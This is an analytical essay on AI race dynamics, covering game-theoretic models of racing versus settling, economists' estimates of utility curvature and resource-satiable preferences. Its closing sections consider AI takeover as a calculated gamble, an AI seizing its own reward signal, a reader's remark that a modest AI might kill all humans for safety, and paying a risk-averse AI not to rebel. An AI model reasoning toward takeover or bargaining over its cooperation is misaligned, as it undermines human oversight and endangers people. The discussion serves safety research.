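The danger of war is the most disputed of the three. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They also think many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they consider an attack more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

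*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a longer list of dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Besides preventive war and a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, the paper lists deliberate misuse, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI that nobody intends. Making AI do what its developers want would directly address only one of these five dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing adds to the risk because, if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

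Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that racing could lower the risk, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader would have to avoid a preventive war and then care enough about safety to slow down. They doubt that the current US administration meets the second condition. Aschenbrenner's argument is also weakest when the race is close, since neither side then has a lead to give up.

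Nobody can measure d directly, and expert surveys give only a rough idea of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers' median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper uses 15% for a race, which is twice the 7.5% limit. However, the surveys did not ask how much the risk differs between a race and a settlement, which the comparison requires.

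### A settlement that may not hold

A settlement can also fail if a rival signs it and then cheats. If the rival honours it with probability q and a cheated party gets the losing outcome, the break-even probability falls to q × p*, as before. With a p* of 0.925, settling is the better choice only if q is at least about 1.08 times p, the party's chance of winning. A party with an even chance of winning needs to be 54% confident that the rival will honour the deal, and one with an 80% chance needs to be about 87% confident. Above a 92.5% chance of winning, even full confidence is not enough unless racing also risks disaster. If racing brings a 15% risk of disaster and settling brings none, a party with a 90% chance of finishing first needs to be only 83% confident, compared with 97% without that risk.

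These figures apply if a party cannot recover from being cheated. But inspections could reveal the cheating early enough for the victim to resume its own programme. If a party with an even chance of winning an open race would still have a one-in-four chance after being cheated, the confidence it needs in its rival's honesty falls from 54% to 37%. Early warning therefore makes a settlement more attractive even if it doesn't make the rival more honest.

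Distrust also limits how far fear of defeat can favour a settlement. However bad defeat would be, p* cannot exceed 1, so a party that thinks its rival is more likely to cheat than to win a race should still refuse to sign. It is also hard to choose without reliable estimates of p and q.

### The values that race models assign to defeat

Published models of an AI race differ in how they rank defeat against catastrophe, and the choice affects their results. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips whose use other countries could verify, and an appendix considers when a state would break an agreement that relied on them. They give a kept agreement a value of 1, victory a value of at most 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If the race that followed carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating would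 be worthwhile only if 1.5 × 0.9 × p were greater than 1, where p is the state's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. This requires p to be above 0.74.

The value of 1.5 for victory is a compromise. States that valued resources in proportion to their amount would put it at 2 or more, and states that wanted little beyond their present position would put it near 1. On the logarithmic scale with a stakes ratio of 10,000, victory is worth 1.08 times as much as a guaranteed half, so a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to deter cheating whatever the odds of winning.

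Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is "likely not realistic", because states would probably prefer conquest by people to destruction by AI. They expect a more realistic value for defeat to make cheating somewhat more tempting, but the effect can be large. If defeat is worth 0.5 on their scale, the chance of winning needed to justify cheating falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If defeat is worth 0.8, it falls to 0.44, which is less than an even chance.

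In a preprint about whether two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues give defeat and disaster separate values. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if it is lower, the loser still shares in the benefits. An uncontrolled AI inflicts a loss of C on both states. C can be larger than 1, so disaster can be much worse than defeat in this model.

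Each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. Racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but if it does finish first, there is a 15% risk of disaster. When the states are equally capable and fairly sure what superintelligence would require, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of finishing first from 50% to about 82%. If the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause when its rival pauses only if C is at least about 1.6, and when its rival races only if C is at least about 8.9.

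These two thresholds produce three of the paper's four "worlds". If C is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause regardless. In the fourth world, one state is well ahead and pauses because it fears disaster, while the weaker one races because it has little chance otherwise. Both thresholds fall if the loser keeps more, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7 instead of 1. They also fall if the states are less certain about what it would take to build superintelligence, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of finishing first.

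If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins in the end, so each has an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.5 when W is 1. With linear utility, a guaranteed half is worth the same. With logarithmic utility and a stakes ratio of 10,000, a guaranteed half is worth 0.925, while racing against a rival that holds back is worth at most about 0.70. Neither state would then have a reason to break a deal to split the gains equally, even if C were zero. A moratorium that also settled how to divide the eventual gains could therefore hold with much less fear of disaster.

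Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present but improving, because concern about losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence that any government puts C above 1.6, since a state gives up far less by setting up a safety institute than by dropping out of a race.

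### When defeat seems worse than a shared risk

A state might accept all of this about disaster and still race, because it would rather share a catastrophe with its rival than submit to that rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

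The example depends on that equal ranking. If China's project carried the same 10% risk of losing control, holding back would mean an 18% chance of Chinese dominance and a 2% chance of disaster, while going ahead would mean a 10% chance of disaster. Leaving aside any gains from victory, the United States should hold back if it considers disaster more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

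Others have ranked the two the opposite way. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. The three warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. The slogan shows that this preference is familiar, though not that a government would act on it, and no calculation can prove the preference mistaken.

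Even in the papers that oppose racing, a state sometimes does better by racing. Katzke and Futerman score the results for each state as 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 5, 3, 1 and 0, and intend only the order to matter. Under both sets of scores, being left behind is the worst result, so a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this part of their scoring, noting that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They also question whether finishing first would bring dominance, because rivals could steal or sabotage the leading AI. They therefore lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, but leave the score for being left behind at 0. If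 the leader can't dominate anyone, the score for being left behind should probably rise too, and if it rose above 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

Their main answer is that the rival's choice isn't fixed. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and one that holds back can still discourage its rival from racing through inspections, sanctions and threats. In the American example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would make holding back the better choice even for a government that considered defeat as bad as extinction.

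Fear of defeat can therefore encourage or discourage restraint, depending on whether restraint protects a state from defeat. In Aarne and Petrie's model, no state is defeated if the agreement is kept. Setting the value of defeat at −0.5, which makes it worse than catastrophe, raises the chance of winning needed to justify cheating from 0.74 to 0.81. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone will probably lose. Raising the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1 makes defeat worse, so the harm from disaster needed to justify pausing alone rises from 5.9 to 8.9.

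## How fast does the value of resources fall off? The measurements

If a party with a curvature (γ) of 0.7 is offered half of everything, its break-even probability is at most about 0.81, however large the growth. With a curvature of 1.24, the break-even probability passes 0.99 once the winner has a million times as much as the loser. A party with an 85% chance of winning should therefore race in the first case and settle in the second. Economists have estimated γ for decades, and their evidence is consistent with values both above and below 1.

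Economists infer γ from how people respond to a pay rise, how satisfied they say they are, and how they save and insure. All of these involve smaller stakes than a choice between half the world's resources and a gamble on the rest, which nobody has observed.

### Wages and working hours

A rise in hourly pay gives workers a reason to work longer, because each hour buys more, but also a reason to work less, because they are richer and each further dollar matters less to them. If marginal utility fell very fast as people got richer, the second effect would far outweigh the first, and people would cut their hours sharply whenever their pay rose.

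The economist Raj Chetty turned this observation into a measurement. In the simplest version, a worker lives on earnings alone, and the value of money doesn't depend on how much free time the worker has. Then

γ = m / e,

where m is how much less the worker earns for each extra dollar of unearned income. The other term, e, is the percentage by which hours rise when pay rises by 1% and the worker gives up enough other income to be no better off. If an extra $100 of unearned income leads someone to earn $20 less, and a 10% pay rise with that adjustment leads them to work 2% more, γ is 0.2/0.2, or 1.

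Without the adjustment, hours respond to pay by e − m, so they rise with pay only if γ is below 1. Real workers may also need more or less money when they have more free time. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) bounds this effect using data on how people's spending changes when their work does. The effect moves the estimate by at most 0.25, so Chetty calculated that γ must be below 1.25 if hours rise with pay, as most studies find. His working paper *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* uses thirty-three studies and finds a mean γ of 1.

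Chetty's data involve large and lasting choices, which is an advantage here, and no gambling. They show how quickly money loses value to people as they get more of it, and expected utility theory then converts that into an attitude to risk. But the mean is 1 with a margin of 0.25, so the true figure could be above or below 1.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

A more direct method is to ask people how happy or satisfied they are and find the value of γ that best fits how their answers rise with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) did this in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, using six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34.

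These figures assume that each step on the happiness scale represents the same amount of utility. If the step from 8 to 9 is a bigger improvement than the step from 3 to 4, the answers make utility look flatter at high incomes than it is. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it only lowered the combined estimate to 1.24. At that curvature, doubling someone's income divides the value of an extra dollar by about 2.4, compared with 2 if utility is logarithmic.

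Gandelman and Hernandez-Murillo (2015), in *Risk Aversion at the Country Level*, estimated γ separately for 75 countries from the 2006 Gallup World Poll and found values clustered around 1. In an earlier version with 80 countries, they could not reject a value of exactly 1 for most countries. They take this as support for logarithmic utility, but a survey of one country may be too small to reject 0.8 or 1.2 either, which makes the support weaker than it sounds.

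### Does wellbeing level off?

If happiness stopped rising at some moderate income, ordinary people could reach maximum utility, and the case for a guaranteed share would be very strong. Kahneman and Deaton's *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010) seemed to find such a point. In about 450,000 responses from Americans, people's daily emotions stopped improving at around $75,000 a year, but their overall evaluation of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income.

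Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for an income above which life evaluations level off, and found none either between countries or within them. In *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 Per Year* (2021), Killingsworth challenged the finding about daily emotions, using about 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed Americans gave on their phones at random moments. Their feelings improved with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

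Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the evidence together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). They found that the older survey measured unhappiness better than happiness, because most people scored at the top of its scale. In the newer data, happiness stopped rising with income only among the least happy fifth or so, at about $100,000. For people in the middle, it kept rising with the logarithm of income. For the happiest 30% or so, it rose faster than the logarithm above $100,000, which implies a curvature below 1 over that range.

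Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) later compared ordinary earners with people who had millions or billions of dollars. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. This is good evidence against an early ceiling, but it doesn't show that utility gets steeper, because the rich in his data were many more doublings above the middle than the middle was above the bottom. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of money on happiness from the effect of a cheerful temperament on earnings.

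### Saving, share prices and a correction

Most economic models take γ from financial behaviour. A household that plans well will save until a dollar spent today is worth as much to it as that dollar plus its return, spent later. Shares tend to pay well when times are good and the household needs money least, so a risk-averse household will hold them only if their average return is high. The consumption Euler equation describes these choices, and economists can use it to estimate γ from records of spending and returns.

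The results vary widely. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies, with a mean of 23.4 and a median of 3.8. The median was 1.3 in economics journals and 17.8 in finance journals, where studies focus on asset prices. Some of the high values reflect a well-known puzzle. Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and household spending fluctuates little, so only extreme risk aversion would explain why people did not buy more shares.

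Researchers and journals also tend to favour results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign. An imprecise study can reach significance only with a large estimate, so the published average is too high. After correcting for this bias, Elminejad and colleagues found a mean of 1 for economics and between 2 and 7 for finance, depending on the technique. They calculate that the bias had inflated the averages about sevenfold. The most common value in the theoretical models they surveyed is 10, which few of the estimates support. A revised version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Relative Risk Aversion*.

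Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating the agreement on 1 in economics as confirmation of the logarithm. A logarithmic household would be fairly willing to shift its spending between years when returns change, but real households seem only about a third as willing. A curve with γ at 1 therefore fits people's attitude to risk better than their attitude to time, which on its own would imply a γ of about 3.

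The table applies each estimate to a party choosing between a guaranteed half of everything and a gamble in which the winner ends up with a million times as much as the loser.

| Evidence | Estimate of γ | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and wages (Chetty) | about 1 | 0.95 |
| Satisfaction, six surveys (Layard and colleagues) | 1.24 | 0.993 |
| Satisfaction by country (Gandelman and Hernandez-Murillo) | about 1 | 0.95 |
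| Saving, economics journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Saving, finance journals (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 0.999999 or more |

When growth is finite, the break-even probability changes smoothly as curvature passes 1. In this example, it is 0.91 at a curvature of 0.9 and 0.98 at 1.1. Few surveys could tell those two curvatures apart, but a party with a 95% chance of winning should race if the curvature is 0.9 and settle if it is 1.1.

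The averages also combine people with different levels of risk aversion. Studies of shareholders find much lower risk aversion than studies of the general population, and people who own a lot may have more influence over an AI race than people who own little.

### What small bets cannot tell us

Choices about insurance and small gambles suggest far higher curvature. Sydnor's *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010) studied 50,000 American home-insurance policies. The typical customer paid about $100 extra a year so that a claim would cost them $500 instead of $1,000. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim, so the extra cover paid out less than $25 a year on average. A household with $100,000 would need a curvature of over 200 to justify paying that much.

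Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) explains why such numbers can't be taken at face value. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110, whatever their level of wealth. Rabin proved that if they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, even a billion dollars.

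The proof repeats one step. Refusing the first bet means that the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100, so an average dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar of the loss. Refusing the same bet when $110 richer means that an average dollar of the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar of the first $110. After $1,100 of gains, a dollar is worth at most 39% of what it was at the start. After $11,000, it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. Even an infinite gain is therefore worth no more than $1,210 would be if every dollar kept its initial value. The same steps in the other direction make each lost dollar worth more than the one before, so a loss of $1,000 counts as more than $1,600 on the same scale.

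The refusal doesn't have to hold at every level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, someone refuses to risk losing $100 to gain $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If they have $340,000, they must also refuse to risk losing $4,000 to gain $635,670.

Since almost nobody would turn down these larger bets, something other than the curve of utility must explain why people refuse the smaller ones. A leading candidate is loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) examined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses count for 1.955 times as much on average. Someone who weighs losses this way refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 at any level of wealth, but accepts a risk of $1,000 to gain $2,000.

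A researcher who estimates a single γ from people's refusals of small bets will therefore find that their utility reaches a ceiling just above their present wealth, and would conclude that almost every power should accept a modest share. Someone with $50,000 would need a γ of about 45 to refuse the $110 bet. With a γ of 1, they would value it at $4.89, 11 cents below its average payout. Wage studies and satisfaction surveys avoid this problem because they compare large differences in income.

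### Jones's choice between growth and survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put γ into a decision about AI itself. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He used the same family of utility functions as the break-even calculations above, plus a constant, ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption per person, measured so that today's American average is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death.

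To set ū, Jones used the amounts that Americans give up to reduce their risk of dying. These imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. With a γ of 2, ū must be 7. Life at today's average consumption then has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7, a gain of one sixth. With logarithmic utility, ū is 6 and utility has no ceiling, so a thousandfold rise in consumption would more than double it, from 6 to 12.9.

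In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

With logarithmic utility, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the risk is 4%. With a γ of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should not start at all in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

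The second model avoids them by calculating the largest one-off risk worth taking. If society declines AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If it accepts AI and survives, consumption grows at 10% a year in one scenario and immediately becomes infinite in another. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

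| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result that Jones finds unappealing. This no longer holds when γ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling. At a γ of 2, people would accept a risk of about 14% to jump immediately to the ceiling if their standard of living would otherwise never change. Ordinary growth would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway, and taking it into account halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

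Jones compares AI growth with life without it, whereas both sides of a settlement would get the growth. His utility function can still be applied to a race and, unlike the plain logarithm, it gives death a finite value. Suppose consumption will rise a thousandfold, and a party can either settle for a certain half of the new total or race and win all of it unless the race kills everyone. Under the logarithmic version of his function, the party should accept up to a 5.4% risk of death for the other half. With a γ of 2, it should accept a risk of up to about one in 7,000.

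In slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones suggests that entrepreneurs' utility may be closer to logarithmic than most people's. He then uses a γ of 2 to estimate how much present consumption is worth giving up for safety. The average over ten million simulations, with extinction risks between 0 and 2%, was about 8% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations.

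### Years of life instead of consumption

The right-hand columns of Jones's table show that the ceiling in his model applies only to consumption. Doubling life expectancy raises the value of life by only about a third, because Jones discounts the future, but that is enough to make a large risk of extinction acceptable again, even with a γ of 3.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the only benefit of superintelligence. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy if that risk is below 97%. He then applies the same type of utility function to years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted for time. He takes a γ of 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35, from studies of how patients value longer lives.

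This is enough curvature to make someone refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which Bostrom thinks most people would refuse. It makes little difference when the prize is 35 times their remaining years. In his simplest model without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. In his fuller models, where waiting makes AI safer, it lengthens the best delay somewhat, but he finds that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

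His 0.26 doesn't contradict the estimates near 1, because people can tire of consumption much sooner than of living. The lower figure would weaken the case for a settlement if a party's lifespan depended on its share of resources, since someone with that curvature would value half the years at only 60% of the whole. But a medical treatment that works for the owner of everything would presumably work for the owner of half, so the prospect of long life is mostly a reason to want AI to succeed, whoever controls the resources.

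### Beyond the range of the data

Household surveys compare incomes that differ by perhaps a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. A thousandfold expansion would add ten more. Nobody knows whether γ stays constant over that range, and Jones's figures suggest that it doesn't even over a smaller one. With his γ of 2, life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. American incomes have risen about 18-fold since 1870 and are some 50 times those in the poorest countries, so this curve implies that most lives ever lived were worse than death. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about $100 a year, which is much less implausible.

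These facts would be consistent if γ were near 1 at low incomes and rose as people got richer. If it kept rising, a half share of a vast total would satisfy almost anyone. But the happiest people in Killingsworth's data are evidence against this, and new goods could keep the utility curve from flattening. In 1870 no fortune could buy antibiotics or a flight across the Atlantic, and a rich man might sincerely have said he had everything money could buy. New goods favour the gamble only if a half share isn't enough to buy them, though. It would be enough for antibiotics, but not for a project that could use all the computing power in the world.

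Applying these estimates to a government requires a further assumption about how it would use its resources. If a state divided them equally among a fixed number of citizens and cared only about their consumption, its γ would be the same as theirs, because dividing every outcome by the population leaves the curvature unchanged. If it instead used extra resources to support more people at the same standard of living, and valued each person equally, doubling its resources would double their value, so its γ would be 0 even if every citizen's were 2. Governments also want resources for military strength, and surveys of household satisfaction don't measure its value, which depends on what rivals have.

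## Who stops wanting more, and who does not

Bostrom calls preferences resource-satiable if a small part of a vast total would nearly fulfil them, as it might for a government with a fixed population to support. He calls them resource-hungry if their holder would always gain substantially from more, as a government that kept increasing its population would. He used this distinction to argue for collaboration in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a March 2025 interview, he described a resource-hungry agent as one that would stake the world on a 50% chance of doubling it. A party with exactly linear utility would be indifferent to that bet and accept it at any better odds.

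The level of resources at which a person's utility flattens matters, as does how sharply the curve bends. One person's wants might cost a million dollars a year and another's a trillion. Today neither has enough, and both may seem insatiable. If the world's resources grew enough, a small share would satisfy both.

### Small fractions of a vast total

Bostrom and colleagues base what they call the cornucopia argument on this effect. They imagine a world that spends 5% of its annual product on guaranteeing everyone an income of $40,000. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world product would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries, and would take about six doublings. Product per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that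 rate the goal is about two centuries away. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects the economy to double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. After a thousandfold expansion, the same income would cost less than 0.4% of world product.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to foreign aid. If a poor state gives away 0.1% of its product, it makes little difference. An extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1%, so going from nothing to 0.1% matters far more than going from 1% to 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. The idea applies to values as well as people. A planner who cares a great deal about cheap meat and very little about animals will allow factory farming in a poor country. Once the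 country is rich enough, even that faint concern for animals is enough to make the planner discourage it.

They conclude that in a very rich world, ensuring some altruism matters more than raising its average level. They note that either many actors with different values or a single very powerful actor could provide that minimum. Sharing power is safer if the actors' values are independent. Suppose each possible ruler has a 20% chance of caring nothing about some value. If one ruler takes everything, there is a 20% chance that nobody will serve that value. If four rulers share the world and whether each one cares is independent of the others, the chance falls to 0.16%.

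The argument applies only to values that compete for resources and that nobody directly opposes. Two collectors who each want to own every painting by Vermeer cannot both succeed, however rich they become. The argument also assumes the number of claimants stays manageable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, so a promise to support everyone's offspring could soon become impossible to keep. If output and population both doubled six times, output per person would not rise at all, which is why they also call for a coordinated policy on creating new beings.

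### Goals and their shapes

Whether having half of all resources is nearly as good as having all of them depends on what someone wants them for. The classification below is rough because people hold the same goal in different ways.

| Goal | What determines its value | Half of everything, compared with all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal consumption | Amount per person | Nearly as good |
| Long life | Medical knowledge, more than wealth | Nearly as good |
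| Security | What rivals hold, and whether defence works | As good only if an equal rival cannot win an attack |
| National survival | Whether a minimum is met | Just as good above the minimum, useless below it |
| Power over others | Share of the total | About half as good, or worse for someone who wants supremacy |
| Spreading an ideology or religion | How many people remain outside it | Much worse if it must include everyone |
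| Number of beings or artefacts | Total amount | Half as good |

Actors whose goals require a minimum share of resources can face extreme choices. If a guaranteed share is enough for a nation to survive, and survival is all it cares about, it should accept the share unless it is certain to win. If the share is slightly too small, accepting it is no better than losing, so the nation should gamble however small its chance of winning, like Bernoulli's prisoner trying to buy his freedom. Near the minimum, a small change in the offer can affect the decision more than a large change in the odds.

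Growth does little to satisfy goals that depend on shares. If a party values only its fraction of the total, in direct proportion, and the loser gets nothing, its break-even probability for a half share is 0.5 however large the total is. A religious or political movement that wants to live by its own rules needs only enough land and income to do so, but one that wants everyone to live by its rules will regard its rival's half as a failure.

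Increasing the number of beings is the clearest example of a goal with no practical limit. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, whose resources could support about 10^35 human lives or at least 10^58 digital minds. Accepting half of the stars would make no difference to someone who wants only a comfortable life, but someone who values each additional life equally, as total utilitarians do, would lose half of the possible value.

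Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live much longer may care more about resources that take a very long time to reach. This enlarges the prize in a race for dominance, but it changes the choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble only for people who could use that many resources.

### Resources as a means

Few people want resources for their own sake, so the shape of their utility over resources depends partly on how well resources serve their real goals. If x units of resources achieve g(x) of a goal, and V is the value of achieving that much, then

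U(x) = V(g(x)).

Suppose a foundation values every cured disease equally, but each cure costs twice as much as the one before. Doubling its budget then buys about one more cure. Its utility is linear in cures and logarithmic in resources, so it will be cautious about gambling with its budget even though it values each additional cure as much as the last.

The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a general reason to expect concave utility: agents carry out their best projects first, and those projects run out. This reasoning fails for a goal that an agent can pursue by repeating the same project forever, such as building identical factories on one planet after another.

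The essay also describes how utility could become steeply convex. An AI that had seized control of its own reward signal might store its reward as a number in memory. Each extra bit of memory would double the largest number it could store. If its utility doubled with every unit of resources in this way, it would give up a guaranteed 10 of 20 units for about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all 20. One reader commented that such an agent would soon gamble away everything it had, so people would rarely meet a powerful one. Another replied that an agent that had already taken everyone else's resources would have nobody left to gamble with.

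Even a party that needs very little may try to control everything to protect what it has. Suppose it needs one unit of resources, which a settlement would keep safe with 99% probability and total control with 99.9%. If it would lose the unit by trying and failing to take control, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99.1%. A satiable party is therefore safe to coexist with unless it is extremely confident of winning or thinks the settlement is fragile. A reader of the essay suggested that, for this reason, an AI with modest needs might find it more reliable to kill all humans than to leave them able to threaten it.

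### When one party wants both

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an agent usually has many preferences. A person wants only so much oxygen but may also want to keep improving the world. If even one preference has no limit, the whole set has no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI with many complex preferences, even if most are easy to satisfy.

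The objection is correct about opportunities that require it to risk nothing, since such an agent will always accept more. The objection is weaker for a gamble, because the agent may have to risk its oxygen to improve the world. Suppose a party needs one unit to meet its basic needs, and values meeting them as much as spending 10,000 units on a project whose value to the party is proportional to the project's size. The table gives the party's break-even probability of winning the gamble when the alternative is a guaranteed half.

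| Total | Loser gets nothing | Loser keeps 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, growth weakens the case for settling for a guaranteed share. When the total is small, the party cares mostly about its needs and will not risk them. As the total becomes vast, the project comes to matter far more than those needs, and the party behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral. With a constant curvature of 1 or more, growth has the opposite effect.

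The last column shows what happens if the winner can be trusted to leave every loser the one unit it needs. The party's needs are then safe whatever it does, so only the project affects its choice. This epsilon-magnanimity would protect people from the worst result of a race, but it could also make a race more attractive to anyone who has ordinary needs and a project that needs a lot of resources.

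*All About Concave and Convex Agents* guesses that human preferences have roughly this form, with utility flattening for a while, then becoming linear once people have improved their own surroundings and altruism becomes their main motive. If so, studies of household income would miss the linear part, because few households are rich enough to reach it. But a person might value an altruistic project only up to a point. A large enough half share would then satisfy both their self-interested and altruistic wants, and the cornucopia argument would apply to them.

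### AI systems that would settle for a wage

An AI system could itself be a party to the choice, if it had goals of its own and some chance of taking control. Developers may also have some influence over the shape of its preferences. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill want its utility to have an upper limit, so that people could buy its cooperation. As an ideal to aim for, they recommend the function

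u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how soon utility flattens. The most that any amount of wealth can provide is 1. With α at 0.01, $100 provides 63% of this maximum and $500 provides 99%. The relative curvature, γ, equals αw, so it rises from 1 at $100 to 100 at $10,000.

Suppose this AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. Rebellion is then worth 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × u(x). The offer must therefore provide a utility of at least 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, which gives the figure of $394. If the AI's trust rose to 90%, about $81 would be enough, but below 50% no offer would work. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about ten cents a day.

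A risk-neutral AI would demand more than half the universe, and the contrast with a risk-averse AI is just as great for smaller requests. Thornley and MacAskill imagine asking an AI to do a task that would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. The risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the risk-averse AI would want $1.99.

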